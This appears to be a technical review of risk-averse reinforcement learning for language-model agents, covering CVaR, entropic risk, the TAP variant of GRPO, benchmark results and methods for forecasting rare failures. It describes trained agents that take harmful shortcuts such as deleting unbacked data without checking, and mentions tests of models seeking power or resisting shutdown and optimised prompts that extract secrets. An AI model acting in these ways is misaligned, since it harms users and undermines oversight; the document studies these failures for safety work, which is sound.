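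Dong and colleagues argue against using the mean reward for agents that carry out harmless requests. They start from two premises. The first is that an agent that takes a shortcut by acting without checking first earns more reward in most episodes, because it needs fewer steps. The second is that people dislike a rare large loss more than its effect on the average would suggest. Economists describe this with a utility function u that rises with the reward r but is concave, so each further point lost lowers utility by more than the last.

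The user's satisfaction with a policy is then its average utility, E[u(r)]. For a concave u, Jensen's inequality gives

E[u(r)] ≤ u(E[r]).

The right-hand side is the satisfaction the user would get if every episode earned exactly the average reward. A policy with uncertain rewards gives the user less satisfaction than that, so its mean reward overstates its worth to them.

A policy's certainty equivalent is the guaranteed reward that the user would value as much as the policy's uncertain reward. The difference between the mean reward and the certainty equivalent is the risk premium, which measures in points of reward how much the mean overstates the policy's value to the user. A risky policy has a larger risk premium than a careful one. If the risky policy's mean reward is higher, but by less than the difference in risk premiums, a method that maximises the mean picks the policy that the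 user likes less.

In Dong and colleagues' worked example, acting directly loses 1.5 points with a probability of 10%, and checking first loses 0.3 points every time. Acting directly has the smaller average loss, at 0.15 points. But a user with the utility function u(r) = −e^(−2r) would accept a certain loss of up to 0.53 points to avoid the gamble, and so prefers to check.

The first premise does not hold for every task. The agent that checks for a backup gives up 0.05 points to avoid an average loss of 0.101, so checking raises its average reward and the two objectives agree. They conflict only when a check lowers the reward by more than the average loss it avoids, but by less than the user would give up for the protection. The second premise is plausible, but how much the user would give up depends on the curvature of u, which Dong and colleagues chose without measuring any user's preferences.

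### Pricing the disaster into the reward

A developer could answer that the mean is a sound target and the penalty is too small. In the worked example, checking has the higher mean reward if the penalty for harm is raised from 1.5 points to more than 3.

This objection is strong because average utility is itself a mean. A developer who knows the utility function u can use u(r) as the reward and maximise its average. Suppose the user of the file-editing agent has the utility function −e^(−0.02r). A loss of 101 points then counts as much as about 327 separate losses of one point. If the penalty were raised to about 326, maximising the mean reward would lead to almost the same precautions as this user would choose. The argument from Jensen's inequality shows that rewards can understate a disaster, but not that averaging is wrong once the rewards are correct.

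Dong and colleagues reply that GRPO cancels the larger penalty when it standardises the rewards. This is true when a group contains only one catastrophic output, and replacing r with u(r) before standardising fails for the same reason. But the cancellation comes from GRPO's estimate, and a mean-only method would still respond to the larger penalty.

### Conditional value at risk and entropic risk

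Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average reward over the worst share α of outcomes. Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, define it as

CVaR_α(R) = E[R | R ≤ q_α],

where q_α is the α-quantile, the reward that separates the worst α of outcomes from the rest. If many outcomes share the reward q_α, only enough of them count to make up the share α. An equivalent formula handles such ties automatically:

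CVaR_α(R) = max over η of { η − (1/α) · E[max(η − R, 0)] }.

The best value of the threshold η is q_α. With α = 1, CVaR is the ordinary mean.

In the running example, the mean reward is 0.7. The worst 10% of answers average −1, and the worst 1% average −10, because a tenth of that 1% are catastrophes scored −100.

CVaR also acts much like a larger penalty. Suppose an action loses Δ points with probability q and nothing otherwise. Its mean reward is qΔ below its normal reward, and its CVaR is qΔ/α below, as long as α is at least q. Choosing α = 1% therefore has the same effect on this decision as optimizing the mean with a penalty a hundred times larger.

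Entropic risk is the certainty equivalent for an exponential utility function. With a negative parameter β, it is

R_β = (1/β) · log E[e^(βr)].

For small variations in reward, entropic risk is approximately the mean minus |β|/2 times the variance. For large variations, the worst outcome dominates, and the scale of the rewards matters a great deal. With β = −2, skipping the backup check has an entropic risk of −96.5, close to the value of a guaranteed catastrophe, even though the files survive 99.9% of the time. A developer who applies entropic risk to raw rewards therefore has to choose β and the penalty for catastrophe together.

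### The worst 1% of eight rollouts

Both measures are averages dominated by rare outcomes, so they are even harder than the mean to estimate from a small group. For example, 92% of groups of eight contain no outcome from the worst 1%.

*Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling* (2014) gives the standard gradient estimate from N samples. It keeps the samples at or below a threshold q̂ and multiplies each one's ∇ log π by

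(R − q̂) / (αN).

The threshold q̂ is the reward of the ⌈αN⌉-th worst sample, where the brackets mean rounding up. With N = 8 and α = 1%, αN rounds up to 1, so the threshold is the worst reward in the group. The worst sample then has a weight of zero and all the others are excluded, so the gradient estimate is zero for every group, even one that contains a catastrophe. For groups of eight, the estimate stays at zero until α exceeds 12.5%. Dropping the threshold and applying the ordinary policy gradient to the worst samples doesn't solve the problem, because the error of that estimate can be arbitrarily large even with unlimited data.

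Larger samples avoid the zero but require more computation. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that CVaR methods learn only from the worst share α of samples, which reduces their sample efficiency by a factor of 1/α. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) describes another problem, "blindness to success", in which training only on the worst outcomes can slow learning because the policy never learns from its good ones. In the running example with α = 1%, good and poor answers both lie at or above the threshold of 0, so the objective does not favor good answers over poor ones.

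*Return Capping* (2025) proposes keeping every sample and lowering any reward above a threshold to that threshold. This uses the data more efficiently when outcomes vary below the threshold. But with a threshold of 0 in the running example, every harmless answer scores 0, so groups without a catastrophe would still provide no training signal. *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees* (Liang and Yu, 2026) steers image generators with a weighted mix of the mean and CVaR. In language-model training, such a mix would keep an incentive for quality but would not make catastrophes appear more often in the samples.

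Ramasubramanian and colleagues found a related limit in their work on rare successes. Their objective gives each reward level a weight of 1/p, where p is the probability that the model reaches that level, so the weight is 1,000 when p = 1/1000. With a group of N rollouts, the weight can be at most N. They point out that the group size therefore determines which objective training optimises, whereas in ordinary policy-gradient training more rollouts only reduce the noise. An objective built the same way for rare harms would have the same limit.

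Even measuring how badly an agent does in its worst cases takes many model calls. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (2026) notes that each run of a language-model workflow takes several calls and that few runs reach the states that cause the worst outcomes.

### CVaR in language-model training

Chaudhary and colleagues' method was an early use of CVaR in fine-tuning. It generates one continuation for each prompt in a batch and trains with PPO. The first iterations use the whole batch so that the model also learns from good outputs. Later iterations gradually discard the highest-scoring continuations until only the lowest-scoring fraction α remains. The method does not subtract the CVaR threshold, so it only approximates the CVaR gradient.

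Researchers trained GPT-2 to continue film reviews positively and to continue other texts without toxicity. On the most negative review prompts, the average sentiment score was −1.16 after ordinary training and −0.44 after risk-averse training. On the two toxicity tasks, where higher scores are better, the average score was also higher after risk-averse training, rising from 1.69 to 2.06 and from 2.56 to 2.83. GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, improved from −1.51 to −1.11 on the reviews in a single run. GPT-2 became slightly worse at predicting ordinary positive text.

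These gains do not show that the method removes rare catastrophic outputs. The batch contains one continuation per prompt, so its worst share is mostly continuations of difficult prompts. A model could improve on those prompts and still delete files once in a thousand attempts at an easy one. Chaudhary and colleagues also tested values of α between 0.2 and 0.4, so the "tail" was 20% to 40% of the batch.

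Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, apply CVaR to the answers for each prompt. They also give α to the model as an input, so that a developer can choose the degree of caution after training. A small network maps α to a mixture of adjustments to the model's attention layers. A second network predicts the threshold η from the prompt and α, and the policy learns from the transformed reward

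η − (1/α) · max(η − G, 0),

where G is the reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the original model.

Predicting the threshold η avoids the zero gradient of the 2014 estimator, because η no longer comes from the same few samples. But a rare catastrophe then produces a very large update. With α = 1% and a threshold of 0, a reward of −100 becomes −10,000, and most groups would still contain no catastrophe.

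Liu and colleagues trained with 32 answers per prompt and values of α from 0.1 to 0.9, then tested values in between. The table shows results for a 70-million-parameter model on a set of harmful requests. Each score is the average over the worst fraction α of 64 answers per prompt, and higher scores are safer.

| Model | Worst 20% | Worst 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | −2.83 | 2.38 below zero |
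| CVaR training at α = 0.1 | 8.48 | 9.14 |
| CVaR training at α = 0.9 | 5.57 | 8.74 |
| Separate model for each tested α | 8.58 | 9.21 |
| One risk-conditioned model | 8.54 | 9.19 |

One adjustable model did almost as well as a separate model for each level. Training for the worst 10% clearly protected the tail better than training for nearly the whole distribution. Even at the smallest training level, the tail contained about three of the 32 answers. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that no generally accepted way to choose α exists, and recommend restricting it to a tested range when the stakes are high.

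### Tail-Aware Post-training

Dong and colleagues' method, Tail-Aware Post-training (TAP), uses entropic risk and changes only how GRPO calculates advantages. For each prompt, it

1. standardises the G rewards as GRPO does, which gives zᵢ;
2. gives each rollout the weight wᵢ = e^(βzᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(βzⱼ), with β = −2;
3. sets the advantage to Aᵢ = 1 − G · wᵢ.

The weights grow exponentially as rewards fall, so most of the negative advantage goes to the worst rollouts. As β approaches zero, the advantages become proportional to GRPO's.

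TAP standardises rewards first because entropic risk on raw rewards depends on the product of β and the group's standard deviation. As the model's rollouts become more alike, that product shrinks and the advantage approaches the difference from the group mean. Dong and colleagues regard this as a flaw, but their utility function implies it, since a user with a fixed aversion to risk cares less about risk when all outcomes are similar. After standardising, the effective aversion on the original reward scale is 2 divided by the group's standard deviation. In the running example, that is about 5 in an ordinary group and 0.06 in a group with a catastrophe, so TAP treats the user as least averse to risk when the loss is largest.

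When a group contains one catastrophe and the other rewards are equal, TAP only rescales GRPO's advantages. In a group of eight, it multiplies them all by 2.60, which takes the catastrophe from −2.65 to −6.87 and each other rollout from +0.38 to +0.98. The ratio between the advantages cannot change, because they must add up to zero and a group with two different rewards has only two different advantages. Because a weight cannot exceed 1, no TAP advantage in a group of G rollouts can go below −(G − 1), whatever the penalty. This limit is −7 for eight rollouts and −31 for 32.

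The methods differ when harmless rollouts earn different rewards. Suppose 27 of 32 rollouts act directly, of which 24 succeed and three cause a catastrophe, and the other five check first.

| Rollout | Reward | GRPO | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts directly and succeeds | 0.90 | +0.42 | +0.99 |
| Checks first | 0.60 | −0.22 | +0.96 |
| Acts directly and causes harm | −0.70 | −3.02 | −9.52 |

GRPO makes checking less likely because a check scores below the group mean, while TAP makes it more likely because the three catastrophes receive nearly all the weight. Summed over the group, the advantage of acting directly is +1.1 with GRPO and −4.8 with TAP.

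### What caution costs in a simple choice

Dong and colleagues first compared GRPO and TAP on bandits, which are repeated choices between a few options, using groups of 16. In one bandit, a safe option always earned 0.6, while a risky one earned 1.3 with a probability of 90% and −1.5 otherwise, for an average of 1.02. GRPO learned to take the risky option, while TAP learned to avoid it. In a version where the risky option earned less even when it succeeded, both methods learned the safe choice.

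Another bandit experiment used US annual returns from 1927 to 2025. Shares returned 12.2% on average but lost an average of 14.4% in the worst 25% of years, while one-month Treasury bills returned 3.3% on average and 0.2% in the worst 25%. After training, GRPO almost always chose shares and TAP almost always chose bills, so TAP gave up nearly three-quarters of the expected return. These results are reliable because they are averaged over 100 random seeds. Whether TAP's choice is better depends on the investor's preferences, which the experiment did not measure. In a third test, which simulated maize planting, the same planting date was best both on average and in bad years, and both methods found it.

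### SafeTask, CAPE-Bench and τ-bench

The main experiments used tasks in which a hidden condition makes an ordinary action dangerous. SafeTask, built by Dong and colleagues, has 918 training tasks and 377 test tasks in 64 business areas. In one task, the agent has to delete three old price tables. In 10% of episodes, those tables hold 1,126 prices that exist nowhere else. The shortcut takes two calls, one to delete all the tables and one to finish. The careful path takes seven calls when there is no hazard.

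A language model wrote the tasks, and Dong and colleagues kept only those where the shortcut had a higher average reward than the best safe path, by 0.03 to 0.30 points, and the safe path did better on the worst quarter of outcomes. Even a perfect maximiser of the mean would learn the shortcut on these tasks, so GRPO does not learn it because of an estimation error.

CAPE-Bench pairs tasks that differ in one hidden fact, such as who owns a file, and that fact determines whether an action is allowed. In the retail tasks of τ-bench, a customer may withdraw a request when the agent asks for confirmation. On both benchmarks, Dong and colleagues set the penalty for checking so that skipping the check earned 0.10 more reward on average, with hazards in 10% of episodes. They sampled hazards more often during training and reweighted the episodes to match the 10% rate.

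Dong and colleagues trained three open models with groups of 32, for 40 steps on SafeTask and 20 on the other benchmarks. The table gives the percentage of hazardous test episodes in which the agent caused harm. Lagrangian GRPO is Girgis and colleagues' method, which uses an adjustable penalty for violations. Dong and colleagues ran the altered penalties and TAP without standardisation only on SafeTask.

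| Method | SafeTask, Qwen3-8B | SafeTask, OLMo-3-7B | SafeTask, Gemma-3-4B | CAPE-Bench, Qwen3-8B | CAPE-Bench, OLMo-3-7B | CAPE-Bench, Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 91.6 | 84.8 | 78.9 | 31.2 | 34.4 | 50.6 |
| Prompt asking for caution, no training | 85.5 | 80.0 | 70.5 | 35.5 | 37.6 | 51.4 |
| GRPO | 99.7 | 99.3 | 99.0 | 86.3 | 86.1 | 98.6 |
| GRPO, negative rewards × 4 | 98.6 | 98.0 | 99.3 | – | – | – |
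| GRPO, negative rewards × 8 | 94.3 | 94.8 | 95.9 | – | – | – |
| Lagrangian GRPO | 99.1 | 97.2 | 96.8 | 91.4 | 71.5 | 67.6 |
| TAP without standardisation | 71.9 | 90.8 | 99.6 | – | – | – |
| TAP | 66.5 | 81.6 | 56.9 | 0.0 | 27.9 | 25.4 |

Models trained with TAP caused less harm than untrained models or those trained with GRPO in every column. TAP's best result was on CAPE-Bench with Qwen3-8B, which learned to ask for permission first in almost every episode. On SafeTask, agents trained with TAP still caused harm in more than half of the hazardous episodes. If each request ran 16 times with hazards at their normal rate, 54% to 78% of requests would lead to harm at least once after TAP, compared with about 87% after GRPO. Telling the untrained OLMo-3-7B to be careful worked slightly better on SafeTask than training it with TAP.

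Training with the adjustable penalty (Lagrangian GRPO) left every model more harmful than before. On SafeTask, the models were nearly as harmful as those trained with plain GRPO. The constraint had some effect on CAPE-Bench, where harm was 15 points lower than with plain GRPO for OLMo-3-7B and 31 points lower for Gemma-3-4B.

TAP's gains did not come mainly from completing fewer tasks. On SafeTask episodes without a hazard, it completed 94% to 99% of tasks, compared with 99% to nearly 100% for GRPO. On CAPE-Bench with Qwen3-8B, TAP completed 94.9% of tasks and GRPO 85.9%, but with OLMo-3-7B, TAP's completion rate was ten percentage points lower than GRPO's. On τ-bench, where only Qwen3-8B was trained, harm fell from 51.2% to 3.1% with TAP and rose to 55.2% with GRPO. TAP completed 20.0% of those tasks and GRPO 13.7%.

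General abilities were mostly retained, with scores on an instruction-following test falling by no more than 0.6 points. However, Gemma-3-4B became worse at recognising when none of its tools applied. Its accuracy fell from 50.8% to 37.5% on one set and from 57.0% to 42.4% on another, which is worrying in an agent meant to be cautious.

These results come from single training runs, except for TAP with Qwen3-8B on SafeTask, which is an average over three. The large gaps between TAP and GRPO are probably not due to chance, because the results agree across models, but small differences may be. For two of the models, every SafeTask request ended with an instruction to use as few tool calls as possible, which probably encouraged shortcuts.

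### The eightfold penalty as a test of standardisation

Dong and colleagues conclude from the runs with larger penalties that the objective has to change, because GRPO still compares policies by their mean reward. The task parameters suggest a different interpretation of these results.

In the task with the price tables, each tool call subtracts 0.05 points and a catastrophe scores −0.70. The shortcut therefore earns 0.90 in nine episodes out of ten and −0.70 in the tenth, an average of 0.74. Multiplying the penalty by eight lowers that average to 0.25. Dong and colleagues required the best safe path to average at least 0.40 and never earn a negative reward, so the larger penalty does not change its average, which is then higher than the shortcut's.

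The same holds for a typical SafeTask task. With a hazard in 10% of episodes and the median penalty of 0.70, multiplying the penalty by eight lowers the shortcut's average reward by 7 × 0.10 × 0.70 = 0.49 points, more than the largest lead of 0.30 that the selection allowed. Multiplying it by four lowers the average by 0.21 points, which reverses the ranking in some tasks but not others. Even the eightfold penalty may not reverse it in tasks with unusually rare or mild hazards.

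Under the eightfold penalty, checking had the higher mean reward in most tasks, so a method that maximised the mean should have learned to check in them. GRPO didn't, and all three models were more harmful than before training. This run is a better test of standardisation because maximising the mean was now the right target for most tasks.

A calculation for the price-table task shows how standardising can produce this result. In it, 27 of 32 rollouts act directly and the other five check first, each earning 0.60. The table gives the total advantage of the five checks, averaged over the number of rollouts that meet the hazard. A positive total makes checking more likely. The two methods use different scales, so only the signs and the changes within a column matter.

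| Penalty | Mean-only | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.59 | −2.10 |
| × 4 | +0.30 | −0.48 |
| × 8 | +1.48 | +0.06 |

With a mean-only method, the eightfold penalty shifts training firmly towards checking. GRPO leaves almost no push either way, because a few groups almost cancel all the others. In these groups, about 6% of the total, none of the 27 rollouts meets the hazard, so the checks have the lowest rewards and GRPO gives them a total advantage of −11.6.

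Training a mean-only method with the larger penalty would have directly distinguished between the two explanations, but Dong and colleagues did not do this. Limited experience may also have contributed, since the untrained agents avoided harm in only 8% to 21% of hazardous episodes, leaving few careful examples to reinforce. However, agents trained with TAP did learn to check more, despite the same starting point and number of rollouts.

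### When the hazard is one in a thousand

If 10% of episodes contain a hazard, 97% of groups of 32 include at least one hazardous episode. If one in a thousand does, only 3% of groups include one. TAP favours caution only when the group contains a catastrophe. In a group without one, the careful rollouts have the lowest rewards, so TAP concentrates its penalty on them. In the group of 27 direct rollouts and five checks, if nothing goes wrong, each check gets an advantage of −5.3 with TAP and −2.3 with GRPO.

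The agent that checks for a backup in half of its eight rollouts shows the effect at low rates. The table gives the average push per group on the log-odds of skipping the check, broken down by kind of group. The CVaR row uses the 2014 estimator on raw rewards.

| Rule | Towards skipping, from groups without a catastrophe | Against skipping, from groups with one |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-only | 0.011 | 0.022 |
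| GRPO | 0.46 | 0.0007 |
| Entropic risk on raw rewards, β = −2 | 0.011 | 0.0009 |
| TAP | 0.48 | 0.0017 |
| CVaR, worst 25% | 0.0004 | 0.10 |

TAP, like GRPO, would train this agent to skip the check, even though checking has the higher mean reward and any risk-averse user would prefer it. TAP's push against skipping is 2.6 times as strong as GRPO's but still less than a hundredth as strong as the push towards skipping, and a larger penalty would not change either ratio. Entropic risk on raw rewards also fails, because the group size limits how large its advantages can become, however large the penalty.

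The mean-only method and CVaR both favour the check, because they keep the size of the penalty. CVaR favours it more strongly, and α does not have to match the catastrophe rate. But both methods depend on very large updates from about one group in 250, so gradient clipping and Adam could remove much of their advantage.

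## Estimating rare risks and sampling them on purpose

A model cannot learn from a catastrophe that training never samples, whatever the rule for computing advantages. A developer can try to estimate the risk from the outputs that training produces, or arrange for the dangerous case to occur more often.

### What a clean record shows

If the catastrophe rate is q, a run of n independent rollouts contains no catastrophe with probability (1 − q)^n. The highest rate that would still leave a 5% chance of such a clean record satisfies

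(1 − q)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n · log(1 − q) ≈ −3. For small q, log(1 − q) is close to −q, so q is about 3/n. If n samples contain no events, then the rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, a result known as the rule of three.

For a clean group of eight, the exact limit is 31%, so the group does not rule out an agent that deletes the user's files in three attempts out of ten. A million clean rollouts give a limit of three in a million. At that rate, a billion uses in deployment would produce 3,000 catastrophes. The limit holds only if the model is fixed, the grader is perfect and the mix of prompts is the same as in deployment. Training changes the model at every update, so a limit computed from a million training rollouts applies to an average over many versions of the model, not to the final one.

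*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) mentions a safety study that found no cases of one kind of misconduct in 2,800 rollouts. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 900. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes direct sampling as prohibitively expensive when a developer needs to tell 99.999% reliability from 99.9%.

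The worst reward in a group is no better a guide to rare risks. Eight independent draws from a continuous distribution divide it into nine parts with the same expected probability, so on average one-ninth of outcomes are worse than the worst draw. That draw has only about an eight-in-a-million chance of being among the worst millionth of outcomes.

### Extreme-value theory

Extreme-value theory is the branch of statistics that estimates events larger than any observed, such as the flood level that a river exceeds once in a thousand years. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) traces its history from Maurice Fréchet's work in 1927 to results by Boris Gnedenko in 1943 and Laurens de Haan in 1970.

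The central theorem concerns the largest of n independent draws. If its distribution settles into a stable form as n grows, after suitable shifting and rescaling, that form must be

G(z) = exp(−(1 + ξz)^(−1/ξ)).

The number ξ is the tail index, although some authors use that name for 1/ξ. When ξ is positive, the tail is heavy and extreme values can be very large (the Fréchet type). When ξ is negative, the values have an upper limit (the Weibull type). When ξ = 0, the formula becomes exp(−e^(−z)), the Gumbel type, which covers exponential and normal distributions.

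Keeping only the maximum wastes data, so statisticians often use every value above a high threshold u. For a loss X, the chance of exceeding the threshold by more than y, given that X exceeds it at all, is approximately

P(X − u > y | X > u) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ sets the scale. At ξ = 0 this is e^(−y/σ).

Small errors in ξ greatly change estimates of extreme losses. Suppose one outcome in a thousand exceeds the threshold and σ is one point. The loss that one outcome in a million exceeds is 1.9 points above the threshold if ξ is −0.5, 6.9 points if ξ is 0 and 61 points if ξ is 0.5. With only ten values above the threshold, the standard error of ξ is about 0.3 when ξ is near zero.

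The extrapolation relies on assumptions that training can easily break:

- One tail shape must continue from the observed values to the extreme ones.
- Conditions must be stable, but each update changes the model.
- No separate kind of failure may lie beyond the data.

The last assumption fails in the running example. Ordinary answers score 1 or 0, and no curve fitted to those two numbers would predict a score of −100. A forecast needs a score that varies continuously and measures how close the model came to a catastrophe, even when nothing went wrong.

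### Forecasting from elicitation probabilities

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses such a score. The elicitation probability of a query is the chance that a sampled answer shows a specified behaviour, which is the catastrophe rate q of a single prompt. When the behaviour is producing a fixed harmful sentence, a developer can compute even a one-in-a-billion probability in one pass through the model.

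The method converts each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

and assumes a Gumbel-type tail. The logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ is then approximately a straight line, aψ + b. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the evaluation set and extend it to the number of queries expected in deployment.

For example, suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has at least one in 10,000. From the first point to the second, −log p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If the straight line continues, −log p falls by a third of its current value each time the number of queries grows tenfold. The forecast is about 0.2% for the worst of 10,000 queries and about 6.5% for the worst of a million.

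The main experiments covered requests for instructions on 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, with 100,000 generated queries for each. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. The forecasts used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the results for 10,000 to 90,000 queries, or up to 500,000 in one test. The table gives the average error, in powers of ten, for these forecasts and for a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores.

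| Forecast | Straight-line tail | Normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability among the queries | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a chosen probability | 0.76–0.84 | 3.3–4.0 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, one answer per query | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The average error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of 50, but a minority of bad forecasts raises that average. In the first test, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth, as were 86% of forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. The straight-line forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the forecast based on the normal distribution.

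Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence or keyword, although a model can express the same harmful content in many ways. A smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled 100 to 500 full answers to each of 10,000 queries and checked them for a keyword. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, but the test required at least a million answers. Another experiment used system prompts to give the model different roles, and used multiple-choice questions to test whether it would seek power or resist being shut down. The error there was 0.06 orders of magnitude.

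Jones and colleagues list several limits. The fit uses ten points, so it is sensitive to the particular evaluation set, which may also be too small to reach the true tail. The evaluation and deployment queries came from the same distribution, so the tests did not cover users who adapt to the model. They did not forecast beyond three orders of magnitude, because checking a longer forecast would take millions or billions of queries.

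### When evaluation lacks the dangerous kind of prompt

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested the same forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic. They scored each prompt by the probability that the reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to show a large error, the forecast from 250 prompts was 1.8 orders of magnitude below the highest score among 2,050 other prompts.

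The forecast error comes from noise, curvature of the tail, and rare kinds of input that the evaluation set lacks. Noise usually makes the forecast too high, while missing inputs make it too low. In a password game where users try to extract a secret from the model, 0.32% of prompts were specially optimised attacks. An evaluation set of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none of these, while a deployment set of 891 has a 94% chance of containing at least one. No forecaster can infer the attack scores from the ordinary prompts if the two are unrelated.

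Their remedy is to fine-tune the model so that its tail is easier to forecast. In the password game, this reduced the squared error by a factor of about 60 and also made leaks far less likely. But when training could raise the risk scores, the forecast improved partly because the model got worse, and the highest leak probability rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The main method therefore blocks gradients that would raise a score. It also needs a deployment-sized set of scored tasks during training, and the researchers tested it only on the kinds of task used in training.

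### Estimating the rate on one prompt

Other methods measure the catastrophe rate on a given prompt. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, first sampled 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it answered each once, always taking the most likely token, but it complied at least once with 74% of them when sampled 10,000 times per request.

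To avoid sampling so much, they add a vector to the model's internal activations that makes harmful answers more common. They sample from this unsafe version and multiply each harmful answer by

w(y) = π(y | x) / π′(y | x),

where π is the original model and π′ the unsafe one. The average over all samples is an unbiased estimate of the original rate. It typically takes 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling, and 500 samples can measure a rate of about one in 10,000. Direct sampling with the same budget would find no failure at all 95% of the time.

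The estimates also depend heavily on how the prompt is worded. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated rate was about one in eight million. The most harmful of 25 ordinary rewordings raised it to 28%. A low estimate for one wording is therefore weak evidence about the rate when another user words the request differently.

Reichherzer and colleagues estimate how often a safety-tuned model fails by reversing the change that safety fine-tuning made, continuing past the original model until failures are common, and then extrapolating back. At each amplification level α, the slope of the log failure rate equals the average of ∂ log π_α(y)/∂α over the failures, so one batch of rollouts gives both the rate and its slope. In 37 of 41 tests, the estimate was within a factor of three of a direct measurement. The method estimated rates as low as about one in 100,000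 from roughly 1,000 labelled rollouts.

Amplification can miss some forms of the failure. A comment on *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, which describes a related extrapolation, gives the example of a model with two rare insults. If the unsafe version makes only one of them more likely, the estimate ignores the other. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes the same weakness in importance sampling. An output that the unsafe version hardly ever produces gets a huge weight when it does appear, and the estimate can collapse.

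Other methods don't need an unsafe version of the model. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) shifts samples, as the model writes, toward partial answers more likely to lead to the rare event. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) breaks a small probability into a chain of larger ones. A one-in-a-million event becomes six successive steps, each with a one-in-ten chance that ordinary sampling can measure.

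### Drawing the hazard more often

An estimate does not change the model, but it can show a developer where to look for failures. The same weighting also lets training draw dangerous situations more often without changing its objective. Let s be a situation the agent may face, p(s) its probability in deployment and p′(s) its probability in training. For any quantity f,

Σ p(s) f(s) = Σ p′(s) · [p(s)/p′(s)] · f(s).

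The ratio w(s) = p(s)/p′(s) is the importance weight. The probability of a situation does not depend on the model's parameters, so multiplying each rollout's contribution to the policy gradient by w(s) gives the same average update as training at the deployment rate.

Dong and colleagues used this design on CAPE-Bench and τ-bench, where they drew the hazard in 40% of training episodes instead of 10%. The weights are

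0.1/0.4 = 0.25 for a hazardous episode and 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 for a safe one.

A group of 32 then contains about 13 hazardous episodes instead of three. On SafeTask, each task kept its own hazard rate, which ranged from 2% to 22%. At 2%, more than half of the groups would contain no hazard.

If the weights multiply only the gradient, the group statistics still describe a world in which 40% of episodes are hazardous. The correct mean and variance are

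μ = Σ wᵢrᵢ / Σ wᵢ and σ² = Σ wᵢ(rᵢ − μ)² / Σ wᵢ.

In an example with 20 rollouts, eight are hazardous and 12 are safe. In half of each kind, the model checks first and gets a reward of 0.7. In the rest, it acts directly and gets 1 if the episode is safe and −1 if it is hazardous.

| Rollout | Number | Weight | Advantage, weighted statistics | Advantage, unweighted statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
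| Acts directly, safe episode | 6 | 1.5 | +0.59 | +0.75 |
| Acts directly, hazardous episode | 4 | 0.25 | −4.10 | −1.97 |
| Checks first, safe episode | 6 | 1.5 | −0.12 | +0.34 |
| Checks first, hazardous episode | 4 | 0.25 | −0.12 | +0.34 |

The weighted mean is 0.75, the average reward at the deployment rate. The unweighted mean is 0.45, which makes checking look better than average when it is slightly worse. Like any poor baseline, this adds noise but leaves the average direction correct, as long as the gradient is weighted. The unweighted standard deviation, however, changes the objective. It is 0.74 instead of 0.43, so it cuts this prompt's influence to 58% of what it should be relative to prompts without extra hazards. TAP also applies an exponential to the standardised rewards, so the wrong statistics would distort its advantages further. Dong and colleagues therefore use the weights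 in the mean, the standard deviation and TAP's own risk weights.

A weighted mean is still slightly flawed because a rollout with a large weight pulls it further towards that rollout's own reward. A weighted leave-one-out mean avoids this.

### What oversampling repairs

Suppose the developer of the agent that checks for a backup in half of its rollouts can stage its one-in-a-thousand hazard at will. The developer oversamples the hazard by including it in 10% of training episodes, and weights those episodes by 0.01 and the rest by 1.11. In a mean-only method, the average update still favours checking, and the variance of a rollout's weighted advantage falls from about 5.1 to 0.05. Oversampling also eliminates single huge updates, so gradient clipping removes much less of the penalty.

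GRPO benefits much less. With groups of eight and weighted statistics, groups without a catastrophe push towards skipping the check by about 0.32 per group on average, while groups with one push against it by about 0.005. Only a third of the groups contain a catastrophe, and they cannot outweigh the rest, however large the penalty.

Leaving out the weights would make hazards count more, because standardisation cancels the size of a penalty but not its frequency. In this example, GRPO teaches the model to check once hazards appear in more than about a quarter of the unweighted episodes. The developer is then training the model as if hazards were more common than they are. That may be a reasonable way to account for their severity, but it can also make the model needlessly cautious.

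Prompts written to provoke failure raise the same issue, because a developer rarely knows how often real users would send them, so the correct weight is usually unknown. Staged failures also need a sandbox, and Schwarzer and Niekum warn that deliberately causing many severe failures can be dangerous even during evaluation.

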